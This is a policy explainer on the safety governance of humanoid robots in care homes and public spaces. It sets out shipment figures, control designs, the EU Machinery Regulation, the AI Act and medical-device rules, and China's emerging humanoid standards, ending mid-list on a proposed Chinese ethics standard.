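# Safety governance of humanoid robots in care and public places

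## What these robots are, where they work and what governing them involves

A general-purpose humanoid robot has a roughly human body, and its maker intends it for many tasks, whereas an ordinary factory robot has one. Manufacturers, most of them Chinese, now ship these robots by the thousand. Some work in shops, theme parks and stations, and a few have reached hospitals and nursing homes. Governing them takes laws, technical standards, inspections and day-to-day supervision, which together determine whether a robot may be sold, who supervises it in use and who is responsible when it hurts somebody.

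Definitions of "humanoid" vary. *Humanoid Factors* (Liu, Sadikoglu and colleagues, 2026) defines a full humanoid as a robot with a torso, a head that carries sensors, two arms that can work together, dexterous hands and two legs, with or without a realistic face. It also recognises partial humanoids, which have a fixed upper body, an upper body on wheels, or a walking body without dexterous hands. For safety, the choice between wheels and legs matters most. A robot on a broad wheeled base stays upright without power, but a two-legged robot is dynamically stable, meaning that it needs continuous powered control to stay upright and falls if someone cuts the power.

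These robots are "general-purpose" mainly because of their software. Older robots repeat movements that an engineer programmed. Newer ones use a foundation model, a large AI model trained on broad data, to interpret instructions and choose or produce their actions.

### From an instruction to a step

*Physical AI* (2026) describes three layers of control in Helix 02, a system from the US company Figure. If a care worker told a humanoid using this system to take a tray to room 12, the top layer would interpret the scene and the instruction and put the robot's behaviours in order. The middle layer combines images from cameras in the head and palms, touch readings from the fingertips and readings from the joints to set a target for every joint 200 times a second. The bottom layer turns these targets into motor commands 1,000 times a second and keeps the body balanced.

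Other designs divide the work differently. In *Beyond Decoupled Control* (2026), a language model splits a long instruction into short subtasks, a second network predicts short sequences of movement ten times a second, and a balance controller receives 50 targets a second. The survey *Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) treats this arrangement of a vision-and-language layer on top of a learned body controller as one of several families of designs.

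The layers exist largely for speed, because a robot that has begun to tip over cannot wait a second for a plan. In *SafeGuard ASF* (2026), which used a humanoid for industrial safety patrols, the reasoning model took between 0.72 and 1.23 seconds to respond, while fixed rules took less than 0.05 seconds, so the designers ran urgent safety actions separately.

Changes to the fast layer also affect how inspectors can check it. Figure reports in *Introducing Helix 02* that one neural network, trained on over 1,000 hours of human motion data and in simulation, replaced 109,504 lines of hand-written code. Inspectors can read code, however slowly, but they have to rely far more on testing to check a network.

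When a robot's software is not good enough, a person often controls it from a distance, which is called teleoperation. In *Toward Humanoid Robots in Construction* (Ali Pour, Martin and colleagues, 2026), one operator controlled a Unitree G1, a Chinese humanoid popular with researchers, using a headset system for the arms and pedals for the legs. The operator succeeded in every tool-carrying trial and 80% of painting trials, but took far longer than a worker doing the job by hand. *Understanding Whole-Body Robot Teleoperation Strategies* tested teleoperation for home care.

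In that 2026 experiment, participants steered a wheeled robot through a cluttered room, and one task was to deliver two medicine bottles within five minutes. Teleoperation adds a remote operator to the chain of responsibility. This person may be in another building or country and sees the resident only through the robot's cameras.

### How many there are and what they do

Counterpoint Research (2026) counted more than 22,000 humanoids shipped worldwide in the first half of 2026, nearly four times as many as a year earlier. It counted over 16,000 more in the third quarter, which brought the total since January above 38,000, as the Russian news agency ПРАЙМ reported in *Поставки гуманоидных роботов в мире в третьем квартале превысили 16 тысяч* (2026). Three Chinese makers, Agibot, Unitree and Ubtech, shipped about three-quarters of that quarter's robots. In all of 2025 the industry shipped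 a little over 13,000, according to the research firm Omdia's figures in Fortune (2026), and the American makers Figure and Tesla each accounted for a few hundred at most.

These numbers are rough. For the first half of 2026, ChinaTechNews' *Humanoid Robot Shipments Surge in China* (2026) reports Counterpoint's figure alongside another count of 19,100 and a Chinese industry alliance's claim of over 30,000 from Chinese vendors alone. Differing definitions may explain part of the gap. Counterpoint's ranking includes Galbot, which makes a two-armed robot on wheels, so its total probably isn't limited to walking robots.

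How the robots are used is just as uncertain. Counterpoint attributed over 60% of first-half shipments to entertainment, data production and research combined, about 19% to service and guidance, 13% to manufacturing and 5% to warehousing. IDC (2026), another market research firm, found that more than 85% of deployments were in performances, education, data collection and guided tours. Yet TechNode (2026) puts industrial and commercial uses at over 70%. These figures could be consistent if "commercial" includes robots rented to dance at events, but the 70% can't be taken as the share of robots doing factory or care work.

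Consumer sites in parks, shops and other public spaces accounted for most of the third-quarter growth in humanoid robot shipments, according to Counterpoint data in 东方财富网's *机构：今年Q3全球人形机器人出货突破1.6万台* (2026). Counterpoint also describes shops, including unstaffed pharmacies, as important places to collect training data, so customers there may be helping to train the robots that serve them.

Humanoids are used less in hospitals. One works in the outpatient pharmacy of a hospital in Shanghai's Pudong district, where it recognises medicine boxes, picks them up and carries them to a dispensing machine. It is still being trained to fill prescriptions and hand medicines over at the window, as 韩 (2026) reports in *机器人进药房、大模型进系统！健麾信息加速布局“AI+医疗”*. Surgical use is still at the demonstration stage. In *Humanoid Robots as First Assistants in Endoscopic Surgery* (2026), a teleoperated G1 held the endoscope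 while a surgeon operated on a cadaver. *In vivo feasibility study of humanoid robots in surgery* (2026) concludes that key technical problems must be solved before humanoids can be used clinically. A German project to adapt the Workerbot9 robot to support nurses and entertain patients is still at the planning stage, as Müller describes in *So soll dieser Roboter künftig Pflegekräfte entlasten und Patienten unterhalten*.

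The clearest case in eldercare is a trial by the Japanese operator Charm Care, which has been testing "cinnamon", a two-legged humanoid from the startup donut robotics, in its nursing homes since July 2026. *Japan's donut robotics and Charm Care Build New Eldercare Business Model* (2026), the startup's press release on APOC Wire, lists patrols as finished and help with nurse calls as work still to come. It also concedes that the AI controlling such robots is at an early stage worldwide. That admission deserves some weight because a company announcing an investment has good reason to sound further along.

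### A humanoid in a care home

A humanoid a step or two beyond the cinnamon trial might carry meal trays, help a resident stand up and remind a resident to take medicine. Carrying trays brings hot liquid and a moving machine into a corridor full of people using walking frames. To help someone stand, the robot must touch them and take some of their weight, so it cannot keep a safe distance. The reminder involves no force, but a wrong name or time could do more harm than a bump in the corridor.

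Factories reduced much of the risk from robots by keeping people away from them. They fence off the machine, train the workers, level the floor and keep the task the same. A care home can do little of this. Its residents are frail, and a push that would not hurt a factory worker may break a resident's hip. Many residents have had no training, and some could not retain any because of dementia. Visitors walk in off the street. The work also changes by the hour, since a resident who stood up easily before lunch may be dizzy afterwards.

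Small error rates add up in a care home. Rachman, Lemon and Brady (2026) point out in *What “Safe Robot” Means* that a robot which makes 10,000 movements a day and acts as intended 99% of the time makes 100 mistakes a day. To make only one, it would have to act as intended 99.99% of the time. Most mistakes would be harmless, such as putting a cup down slightly out of place, but a care home cannot work out from the percentage alone which ones would be.

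### Does the work need a human shape?

Liu and colleagues argue that a humanoid can use doors, stairs, furniture and tools without expensive alterations because these already suit a human-sized body. *SafeGuard ASF* describes an industrial site where 23% of the critical equipment stood on raised pipe racks, which a walking robot could reach. The robot also fitted through passages 0.6 metres wide. Liu and colleagues also argue that recordings of people at work are plentiful, and that a robot with a similar body can learn from them in a way that most other machines cannot.

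In *Responsible Humanoids*, Lemaignan, Moon and colleagues (2026) see few concrete uses for humanoid robots and name bin handling by Agility Robotics as a rare exception. Walking robots use a lot of power just to stay upright, and their falls create a kind of risk that existing standards for mobile and industrial robots do not cover well enough. They also object to the robots' human appearance, because a gaze or a gesture can win trust before anyone has shown that the machine is reliable, and a person who trusts it too much may step in too late when it malfunctions. They cite evidence that some older people who live alone find certain companion robots infantilising.

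The position paper draws on earlier research and reports no new measurements. Its criticism that humanoids have few uses is also slightly dated, because their use in shops and public places has grown since it was written. Still, there is some support for its argument in the market. Keenon, a Chinese company with over 100,000 service robots in use, assigns flexible work to humanoids but leaves frequent delivery and cleaning to specialised machines, according to its press release (AAP, *Global Commercial Service Robot Shipments Leader KEENON Puts Humanoids to Work*, 2026). Under that arrangement, a cart would deliver the meal trays.

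The best answer to the critics is that one humanoid could do many different tasks. A care home could buy a cart for the trays, a hoist for standing up and a tablet for the reminders, and each would probably do its own job better than the humanoid. But the home would have three machines to store, charge and maintain, and none of them could pick up a resident's dropped glasses. Each further task the software learns strengthens the case for the humanoid, provided the robot does it reliably, which makers have yet to show in care.

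That answer justifies arms and hands better than it justifies legs. Care homes that accommodate wheelchairs already have lifts and level floors, and a human-like upper body on a stable wheeled base would keep most of the benefit while removing most of the danger of falling. *X2-N* (2026) describes a compromise that combines wheels with legs, because repeated footsteps use energy and complicate movement. Rachman and colleagues expect much of the AI-driven machinery of the near future to look less human. For a single-storey care home, the case for legs looks weak at present. Regulators still have to deal with legged robots, because companies are selling them and Charm Care is already trying them out.

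### The people and companies involved

Seven parties have a part in what the care-home robot does.

| Party | In the care home | What this party controls |
|---|---|---|
| Model developer | The company that trains the foundation model | How the robot interprets instructions, and when the model changes |
| Manufacturer | The company that builds the robot and sells it under its name | Strength, speed, sensors, emergency stop, declared use |
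| Integrator | The firm that fits the robot to the building | Maps, task settings, links to the nurse-call system |
| Deployer | The care home itself | Which tasks the robot does, for whom, and with how many staff nearby |
| Supervisor | A nurse on shift or a remote operator | Whether to step in at a given moment |
| Resident | The person receiving help | Whether to accept it |
| Bystander | A visitor, a roommate, a cleaner | Very little |

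These roles overlap. Figure develops both the model and the body. Donut robotics starts with hardware that another company makes overseas, changes the chips and is beginning to assemble the robots in Japan, so two companies have shaped the machine before it reaches a resident. Charm Care, the deployer, is buying ¥300 million of donut robotics' shares. The purchase gives it a financial interest in the trial going well and may give it more influence over the design.

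The division of responsibility between the parties leaves gaps. Lemaignan and colleagues describe developers reusing the same software in factories, schools and eldercare without systematically adapting or checking it for each setting. The developer can then deny responsibility on the grounds that it never promised a care robot, and the care home on the grounds that it bought a finished product. Lemaignan and colleagues propose extending responsibility over the robot's whole life, including use and maintenance.

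### Four tasks of governance

*Certifying* the robot comes before sale and involves checking its safety functions and defining its safe state. Safety functions are the parts of the control system whose failure would immediately raise the risk of injury, such as the emergency stop. The safe state is the condition the robot must reach when something goes wrong. Many safety rules treat "power off" as safe, but a walking robot falls when switched off. This mismatch is known as the fail-passive gap.

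*Monitoring* begins once robots are in use. It means collecting reports of serious incidents and near misses. Serious incidents are deaths, serious injuries and comparable harm, though the threshold differs from law to law. Near misses are events that could have injured someone but did not. A care home that sees one odd stumble may dismiss it, but a manufacturer with reports from 200 homes might notice that all the stumbles followed the same software update.

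*Overseeing* means that a nurse or remote operator watches the robot as it works and can intervene. It only works if that person has the time, the view and the means to do so. *Assigning responsibility* comes after harm, when a court, an insurer or a regulator decides who pays and who must fix the fault. If the resident falls while the robot is helping her stand, that decision will depend on records of what the sensors registered, which version of the model was running, and whether anyone was watching. Somebody has to plan for those records long before the fall.

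### Laws, standards and the check before sale

A law is binding and usually states the result a manufacturer must achieve, for example that a machine must not endanger the people around it. A technical standard gives the details, such as how to test an emergency stop or how hard a moving arm may press against a body. Committees of experts write standards, and companies can generally choose whether to follow them, unless a law or contract makes them compulsory.

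In the European Union, a manufacturer that follows a harmonised standard gains a legal presumption that its product meets the matching EU requirements. It can choose not to follow the standard, but it must then show in another way that the product is just as safe, which tends to cost more and leaves more room for argument.

Conformity assessment is the procedure for showing that a product meets the legal requirements before it is sold. The manufacturer identifies the hazards, reduces them, tests the result and documents all of it. Manufacturers can carry out the whole procedure themselves for many products, but for some riskier ones the law requires a notified body to take part. This is an independent organisation that an EU state has designated to assess conformity. Notified bodies are usually private testing and certification firms, and the manufacturer pays their fee.

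Whether a product counts as a medical device depends on its intended purpose, which is the use the manufacturer declares. For a care-home robot, carrying trays is plainly not medical. Reminding residents to take their medicine could count as a simple alarm or as part of their treatment, depending on what the manufacturer declares, so the same robot might face a different set of checks.

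## What European Union law requires before a humanoid robot is sold

Three European Union laws determine what a manufacturer must do before it sells the care-home humanoid. The main one is *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2023), or the Machinery Regulation, which applies from 20 January 2027 and replaces a 2006 directive. The AI Act, a general law on artificial intelligence, adds rules for some of the software, although lawmakers reduced its direct effect on machinery in July 2026. The Medical Device Regulation applies if the manufacturer declares a medical purpose.

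The Machinery Regulation has no separate category for robots. It defines machinery as linked parts, at least one of which moves, that have a drive system and are joined together "for a specific application". A general-purpose humanoid does not fit that last phrase neatly, but Mahler (2024), in *Smart Robotics in the EU Legal Framework*, concludes that robots will ordinarily count as machinery unless an exclusion applies. The definition also covers a machine that lacks only the software for its manufacturer's intended application, so a company cannot avoid the law by selling a robot without that software and adding it later.

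### Which robots fall outside the Machinery Regulation

Several exclusions from the Machinery Regulation could matter for humanoids. The Regulation does not apply to equipment made specifically for fairgrounds or amusement parks, machinery intended to move performers during artistic performances, or machinery specially designed for research and for temporary use in laboratories. It also excludes household appliances intended for domestic use, to the extent that the EU's rules on low-voltage or radio equipment cover them. It is debatable whether a walking robot that does chores is a "household appliance". If it is, a manufacturer that sells the same model to families and care homes might have to follow the Regulation only for the care homes, although a frail person could live in either place.

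The Regulation very probably covers a humanoid that dances for visitors in a museum. Mahler writes that robots used in amusement parks or for artistic performances fall outside the Regulation, but the wording of the exclusions is narrower. The first covers equipment specific to amusement parks. A museum is not an amusement park, and a general-purpose robot is not specific to one. The second covers machinery that moves performers, such as a rig that lifts an actor above a stage, whereas the museum robot is itself the performer.

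The museum might instead rely on the rule for exhibitions. Member states must let companies display non-compliant machinery at trade fairs, exhibitions and similar events, provided that a visible sign states that the product does not comply and will not be available until it does. This rule covers a prototype shown on a stand for a weekend, but it probably does not cover a robot that greets visitors every day, because the museum would then be using the robot for its intended purpose, which amounts to putting it into service. The research exclusion does not cover a care home that tries out a prototype either, because a care home is not a laboratory.

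### Assessing risk over the robot's whole life

Under the European Union's machinery rules, the manufacturer starts by setting the machine's limits, including its intended use and any reasonably foreseeable misuse. It then identifies the hazards, estimates how severe and how likely each injury would be, and decides which risks it must reduce. To reduce them, it must first try to design the hazard out, then add protective measures, and finally warn users about any remaining risk. For a robot carrying hot soup along a corridor, the manufacturer would consider a lidded container before a warning label.

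The manufacturer's risk assessment has to cover foreseeable misuse, which matters a great deal in a care home. The instructions may say that the robot only carries trays, but a resident who loses her balance will grab the robot's arm if it is the nearest support.

The assessment also covers the machine's whole life, from transport to scrapping. For a machine that learns, it includes hazards that the manufacturer can foresee at the time of sale from the way it intends the machine's behaviour to evolve. A company that sells a tray-carrying robot and plans for it to learn to help people stand should assess that skill before the sale. It cannot assess skills that nobody has thought of yet, and these may be most of a general-purpose robot's skills.

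The manufacturer must consider psychological stress as well as injury. Mahler gives the example of a robot whose height intimidates patients or children. Vecellio Segate and Daly (2023), however, argue in *Encoding the Enforcement of Safety Standards into Smart Robots* that the law still leaves large gaps for learning robots that work beside people, and they want a separate EU regulation on safety at work with such machines. The wording of the law partly supports their criticism, because it mentions psychological stress but sets no measure or threshold for it.

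Some of the physical requirements are hard for two-legged robots to meet. A machine has to be stable enough not to overturn or fall, and a loss of power must not create a hazard. A dynamically stable robot, which needs power to keep its balance, fails both requirements if its battery cuts out beside a resident. In general, a machine must also cut the energy to its motors once it has stopped, but this rule does not apply to the "travelling function" of mobile machinery, which in a humanoid presumably means walking. The Regulation therefore does not appear to require a walking robot to cut power to its legs when it stops.

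A manufacturer could also rely on a general clause for objectives that cannot be met given the state of the art, but it must still come as close to them as possible. That argument looks weak wherever a wheeled robot could do the same job.

### Limits on what the robot may learn

Under the Regulation, a control system with self-evolving behaviour, meaning behaviour that changes through machine learning, must not let the machine act beyond its "defined task and movement space". The system must record data on safety-related decisions, and each record must be kept for a year. People must be able to correct the machine at all times.

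The manufacturer also sets the limits of the safety functions in its risk assessment. Neither the robot nor its operators may change settings or rules in a way that could create a hazard, even while the robot is learning. For example, if the manufacturer has set a minimum distance of half a metre from anyone using a walking frame, the robot may learn a quicker route only if it still keeps that distance.

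Mahler doubts that the limit on task and movement space will be easy to apply. Users normally decide what a robot does and where, and they often change their minds. A software update or a new hand may also require a wider limit. He leaves the problem to future technical standards. It may be worse than he suggests for a general-purpose robot, because the limit rules out almost nothing if the manufacturer defines the task as "assisting in a care home", and the robot is no longer general-purpose if the manufacturer lists every task.

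Much also depends on the meaning of "self-evolving", which the Regulation does not define. Many foundation models learn during training and then stay fixed until the next update. On a narrow reading, a robot with a fixed model does not evolve after sale, so these special limits do not apply to it. The reference to an "intended evolution" in the rules on risk assessment supports this reading. A wide reading covers any behaviour a machine has learned. According to Mahler, lawmakers' reasons for the stricter rules include opacity and dependence on data. The wide reading fits these reasons, since a fixed network is just as opaque as one that keeps learning.

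### Protecting the control software

The manufacturer must identify the software and data critical to meeting the safety requirements and protect them against accidental or deliberate corruption. The robot must be able to show at any time which safety-relevant software is installed and must collect evidence of any intervention in that software, legitimate or not. Connecting another device, such as a nurse-call system, must not create a hazard. The control system must withstand foreseeable attacks by outsiders. A lost wireless connection must not endanger anyone, which is particularly important when the robot is teleoperated.

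The robot must also keep a log of interventions and new versions of its safety software for five years after each upload. The Machinery Regulation states only one use for this log, which is to prove conformity to an authority that gives reasons for asking. The regulation therefore gives an injured resident no right to see the log, though Mahler points out that other legislation may require disclosure. The Product Liability Directive governs the resident's claim for damages.

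### When an update creates a new manufacturer

Whoever makes a "substantial modification" to a machine takes on the manufacturer's duties, including a fresh conformity assessment. A software update can qualify, but only if it meets every part of the definition:

- The change comes after the machine has been sold or put into service.
- The manufacturer did not foresee or plan it.
- It affects safety by creating a new hazard or increasing an existing risk.
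- Dealing with that risk requires either new guards or protective devices that entail changes to the safety control system, or extra measures to keep the machine stable or strong enough.

Suppose an integrator retrains the tray-carrying robot to support residents as they stand. The manufacturer never planned this change, and a resident's weight can pull the robot over, so it needs extra measures to stay upright. The integrator therefore becomes a manufacturer in law and must declare on its sole responsibility that the robot complies. The same would apply to a care home that did the retraining itself, but not to a family that modified its own robot for its own use, because the Regulation exempts non-professional users.

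An update that the manufacturer planned from the start is not a substantial modification, however much it changes the robot's behaviour. The original risk assessment should have covered it. But the definition sets no minimum level of detail for the plan, and manufacturers have a reason to describe future updates broadly.

Some dangerous changes are not substantial modifications under this definition, which suits presses and cranes better than language models. For example, an unplanned update might make the robot confuse two residents' names when it reminds them to take medicine. This update would not count, because no guard or stabiliser could fix the problem.

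### When a notified body must take part

Manufacturers may assess most machinery themselves, but the European Parliament's *Regulation on machinery products* lists six categories that a third party must assess. Two of them concern machine learning: separately sold safety components with self-evolving behaviour that ensure safety functions, and machines with such systems built in.

For these categories, the manufacturer can choose among three procedures involving a notified body. The notified body can examine the design, after which the manufacturer checks that production matches it, or it can assess the manufacturer's whole quality system or verify each unit individually. For a machine with a built-in learning system, the compulsory assessment covers only that system, so a notified body's number on a humanoid does not mean that an independent expert has approved the whole robot.

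A robot that moves autonomously must either work in an enclosed zone or carry devices that detect people and obstacles. Where relevant, the manufacturer must also provide a means of remote supervision. Mahler suggests that a hospital could confine transport robots to its pharmacy or laboratory wing. A care home cannot fence off the corridor to the dining room, so its robot would need detection devices. If a self-evolving vision system recognises people and stops the robot, a notified body must take part in the assessment. If the manufacturer buys a conventional laser scanner instead, the scanner's maker can assess it without a notified body, provided it follows harmonised standards that cover all the relevant requirements. A language model that only plans the order of the meal round has no safety function, so the manufacturer can assess it alone.

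Balancing is harder to classify, because the Regulation defines a safety function as one that serves a protective measure. Figure uses a single learned network for whole-body control, which keeps the robot from falling on people but also controls its ordinary movements. A manufacturer would probably call balancing normal operation, but an authority could answer that it is a safety function because nothing else prevents the fall.

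Manufacturers therefore have a reason to keep safety functions in fixed code, separate from the learned software, as the *SafeGuard ASF* patrol robot does for speed. This separation may well be safer, but it also means that a humanoid whose ordinary movements all come from a neural network could enter a care home after being assessed only by its manufacturer.

The European Commission can extend the compulsory list. When deciding whether to do so, it must consider the severity and likelihood of harm, the number of people exposed, and data on accidents and "close calls". A category with a serious inherent risk qualifies if, for example, harmonised standards are lacking or experts are unsure how to assess the risks of a new technology. Walking humanoids might well qualify.

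### How the 2026 amendment changed the AI Act

Under Article 6(1) of the AI Act, an AI system is high-risk if it is a product covered by one of the laws in the Act's Annex I, or a safety component of such a product, and the product requires third-party assessment. For products in Section A of Annex I, the Act's high-risk duties apply directly, on top of the product law. For products in Section B, lawmakers write matching requirements into the product law instead. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), in force since 27 July 2026, moved machinery from Section A to Section B.

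The Commission must now add the AI requirements to the Machinery Regulation through a delegated act, which changes parts of a law without a full legislative procedure. The Parliament or the Council can block the act but cannot rewrite it. The new requirements must apply by 2 August 2028. They must reflect the AI Act's rules on matters such as risk management, training data, human oversight and cybersecurity, and its articles on quality management, logs, monitoring after sale and reporting serious incidents.

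That plan largely leaves out deployers. Article 26 of the AI Act, which sets duties for organisations that use high-risk systems, no longer applies directly to safety systems in machinery, and the Commission does not have to carry it over. The care home's duties will have to come from elsewhere, such as national rules on protecting people who use machines, which the Machinery Regulation allows.

The AI Act still reaches a humanoid in other ways. Mahler distinguishes a robot's safety systems, which come under the Act by way of machinery law, from other software on the robot, which comes under it directly, just as it would on a laptop. The amendment removed most duties for the safety systems and left the rules for other software in place. The remaining rules include these:

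- Article 6(1) still settles whether a safety system is high-risk. A new Article 60a lets member states permit trials of such systems in real conditions, under a plan agreed with the authorities.
- The Act's bans apply to the robot's other software. Mahler's example is emotion recognition at work, so a robot generally may not read the moods of the nurses.
- Software that reads residents' emotions could be high-risk in its own right, with duties from 2 December 2027.
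- Manufacturers and care homes must support their staff's understanding of AI, though they need not guarantee any particular level.
- Providers must mark synthetic speech, text and images as artificially generated.
- The developer of a general-purpose AI model has separate duties for the model itself.

Supporters of the change argue that it spares manufacturers a double assessment. EUROGIP, a French organisation that follows occupational risks in Europe, explains in *Machinery Regulation 2023/1230* (2026) that a manufacturer could otherwise have faced one assessment of a safety component under the AI Act and another of the complete machine under machinery law.

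This argument is weaker than it first seems. Under the original arrangement, as Mahler described it, the AI assessment of an emergency stop would have followed the machinery procedure, with the AI requirements added. The duplication was mostly in the details. Both laws covered human oversight, and they required different records. One required a year of data on safety decisions, and the other required at least six months of event logs. This was a nuisance, but a manufacturer could have met both time limits by keeping everything for a year. In the same amendment, the European Union's lawmakers described the AI Act as complementing the product laws "without duplicating them".

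One argument against the change is the gap until 2028. From January 2027 manufacturers must comply with the Machinery Regulation's own limits on learning, but they will have no binding AI Act requirements on, for example, the quality of the data used to train a safety system. The amendment also postponed the high-risk duties for every product in Annex I to 2 August 2028, so the move to Section B did not cause this gap by itself. The move matters if the Commission is late or writes weak rules, because the AI Act's duties would have applied automatically on that date if machinery had stayed in Section A. EUROGIP thinks lawmakers meant to reorganise the duties, not abolish them, but it also expects the result to depend on what the delegated act contains.

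### When the robot becomes a medical device

EU law treats a product as a medical device if its manufacturer intends it for a medical purpose, such as treating or monitoring a disease or compensating for a disability. The label, instructions and advertising all count as evidence of that intent. Manufacturers can generally assess devices in the lowest risk class themselves, while higher classes need a notified body. Medical-device law takes precedence over the Machinery Regulation for any risk it deals with more specifically.

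The manufacturer's choice of words has mattered more since July 2026, because medical devices stayed in Section A. If the humanoid is a medical device that needs assessment by a notified body, and its AI is a safety component or the device itself, the high-risk duties will apply directly from 2 August 2028. The Commission may lift any of these duties that medical-device law already covers. A manufacturer can keep selling a model it lawfully put on the market before that date, as long as the design does not change significantly.

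A company that wants fewer checks therefore has a reason to present help with standing as a convenience. The benefit is limited, because its sales literature must not contradict its safety instructions, and its risk assessment must still cover the foreseeable risk that frail residents will lean on the robot.

The table applies the three laws to the care-home robot's tasks.

| Task | Machinery Regulation | AI Act | Medical Device Regulation |
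|---|---|---|---|
| Carrying meal trays | Applies. The maker can assess the robot itself unless a self-evolving system ensures a safety function, such as stopping for people | High-risk requirements for such a system arrive through the delegated act, by August 2028 | Does not apply |
| Helping a resident stand | Applies, possibly with the extra requirements for lifting people | As for trays, but with direct high-risk duties from August 2028 if the robot is a medical device that needs a notified body | Probably applies if the maker presents the robot as compensating for a disability |
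| Reminding a resident to take medicine | Applies to the robot, but offers little specific protection against a wrong name or time | Marking of synthetic speech. Direct high-risk duties if the software is a medical device that needs a notified body | Probably not for a simple alarm. Probably yes if the software adapts the treatment to the resident's condition |

Helping someone stand is the hardest task to classify. The European Union's machinery rules define lifting as moving a load, which may be a person, in a way that involves a change of level. A resident rising from a chair arguably changes level. But the detailed requirements don't fit a humanoid's arms. They assume a platform or cabin, and as a general rule the person being lifted should have the controls, which should work only while held down.

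One lifting requirement that applies directly to this task is that the load must not fall freely, even if the power fails completely. Brakes in the robot's arms might be enough to hold the resident if the robot has a stable wheeled base, but a two-legged robot cannot stay upright without power.

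## What China, the United States, Japan and the United Kingdom require

China is writing rules specifically for humanoid robots. The United States, Japan and the United Kingdom mostly apply existing laws on machinery, medical devices, workplaces and care homes. Those laws do not require a robot to have official approval merely because it is a humanoid.

### Which Chinese standards are binding

Under China's Standardization Law, nobody may make, sell or import a product that fails a mandatory national standard, and regulators can penalise companies that do. Other national standards, and the sector standards that ministries write, are only recommended, even if they use the word "must".

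Four Shanghai bodies signed China's first guidelines for governing humanoid robots at the 2024 World Artificial Intelligence Conference. They were a law society, an industry association, a standards committee and a research base connected with the city's courts, according to IoT World Today's *Shanghai Publishes First-Ever Humanoid Robot Governance Guidelines*. The guidelines ask companies to protect human dignity, prepare for emergencies and train people to use the robots lawfully. They did not have even the status of a recommended standard, and following them is voluntary because none of the four signatories can fine a company or stop a sale.

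### The February 2026 system and the robot register

National work on standards began in earnest when a technical committee of the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology (MIIT) released a standards system on 28 February 2026. By then China had more than 140 humanoid makers and over 330 models, as the state broadcaster CGTN reported. More than 120 research institutes, companies and users helped to write the system, which has six parts:

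- common foundations
- "brain-inspired" intelligence and computing, which covers data and the training and deployment of models
- limbs and components
- complete robots and their integration
- applications, meaning development, operation and maintenance in each setting
- safety and ethics, which apply throughout a robot's life

China's standards system for humanoid robots is a plan for standards and is not binding. Much of it was still unwritten when it was released. SESEC, a European project that follows Chinese standards work, lists 14 related projects in *China's First Standards System for Humanoid Robots and Embodied Intelligence*. Two were awaiting approval, and most of the others were at the drafting or comment stage. One, a scale for grading the intelligence of robots, was listed as "canceled".

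The most practical result so far is a register of individual robots, which the committee launched in June 2026 together with a standard on managing humanoids from production to scrapping (周, 2026, *人形机器人拥有“身份证” 行业探索全生命周期管理*, Xinhua). Every robot receives a permanent 29-character code, and every humanoid sold or used in China is supposed to be on the register. A firm that replaces a key part needs authorisation, and must then relink the code to the robot and retest the robot. By June the register held more than 28,000 robots from over 100 companies, more than twice the roughly 13,000 that the whole industry shipped in 2025.

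The committee's chairman, Xie Shaofeng, justified the scheme by arguing that, without trustworthy data records, it is hard to tell after an accident whether the user made a mistake or the product was defective. The code solves only part of that problem, because it identifies the robot and its maker but does not record what the robot did.

The standard's legal force is also limited. SESEC had listed it in February as a planned sector standard, a type that is only recommended. More than 30 leading makers and a group of cities including Beijing and Wuhan have agreed to promote the scheme. A care home could refuse to buy an unregistered robot, but otherwise registration depends on the makers' cooperation.

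Standards for particular settings have started with industry. In June the ministry proposed standards for electrical substations and appliance factories (周, 2026, *我国拟制定标准推动人形机器人走进更多场景*). The argument for substations is that wheeled robots cannot reach about 30% of the inspection points, which does not apply to a care home with lifts and level floors.

### A plan for 100 standards, and the first six

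In August 2026 the ministry published a draft guide for building the national system, with comments open until 23 September. It proposes at least 100 key standards by 2028, with a target of more than 200 companies promoting and applying them, according to Xinhua's *China proposes formulating at least 100 key standards for humanoid robots* (2026). The draft defines humanoids as AI-driven "intelligent terminals" that have human-like forms and abilities and can perform complex tasks autonomously. It calls for a method of grading their capabilities, which was also the subject of the cancelled project, and for standards on assessing their social impact. Like the February system, the guide creates no duties for makers or care homes. In an August interview with 杨 (2026), an official from the committee's secretariat said the framework for safety standards was still being researched.

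China published its first six national standards for humanoid robots in October, and they apply from 1 April 2027, according to Sina's *首批人形机器人领域国家标准发布* (2026). Five set technical requirements and one covers testing in simulation. RFID世界网's *首批六项人形机器人国标发布* (2026) describes them as recommended, so a maker could lawfully sell a robot that does not meet them.

E Lei, whose organisation led the drafting of the part on movement, explained some of the numbers in Qianlong's *从“各说各话”到“同尺可比”* (2026). A robot near people should move at no more than 0.5 metres per second, about half an adult's strolling pace. It should update its information about its own body at least 200 times a second. It should succeed in at least 90% of attempts to grasp a rigid object with one arm, and at least 85% with a soft or easily damaged object.

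The speed limit would help in a care-home corridor, although a slow robot can still fall on someone. The grasping figures mainly help buyers to compare products. A robot that failed to grasp one cup in ten would meet the standard but would be too unreliable to serve hot soup. E describes the figures as a minimum, which is reasonable for a young industry, but compliance is not evidence that a robot is ready to work among frail people.

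### The mandatory ethics standard proposed in December

Public debate in China had meanwhile moved to emotional attachment to robots. In June 2026 the manufacturer UBTech launched the U1, a lifelike humanoid that it sells for "emotional companionship". The U1 had more than 13,000 advance orders by early July, according to China Daily's *Calls for ethical home robot boundaries* (2026). Two industry bodies responded with a voluntary initiative on companion robots, and UBTech stressed that its machines were "not boyfriends, girlfriends or partners".

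China's science ministry issued ethics guidelines for robot research and development on 30 November. The guidelines ask developers to mark robots clearly as robots and to let people suspend or stop them, according to People's Daily Online's *China releases ethical guidelines for intelligent robot research, development* (2026). They also ask developers of robots for older people to prevent over-reliance and emotional manipulation. The report mentions no penalties. A separate regulation on AI ethics goes further by requiring organisations that create AI systems to set up an ethics review committee or hire an outside one. China released the final trial version in April 2026, according to CSET's *(Trial) Measures for Artificial Intelligence Technology Ethics Management Services*, a translation of the earlier draft. The committees review the technology during development but do not inspect each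 robot before a care home uses it.

On 2 December 2026 MIIT proposed nine mandatory national standards for humanoids, including one on ethical design. 周 and 张 (2026), in *我国拟制定标准规范人形机器人伦理设计要求*, list what the ethics standard is meant to contain:

- The robot must keep reminding people that it is a robot for as long as it is switched on.
- Makers must limit "excessive emotional companionship", and the robot must not lead users into emotional dependence.
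- The user must actively confirm intimate physical contact.
- One click must turn off the robot's emotional mode.
- The robot must carry a unique code that nobody can alter.
- The robot must protect privacy automatically in private settings, and its stored data must be destroyed irreversibly when it is scrapped.

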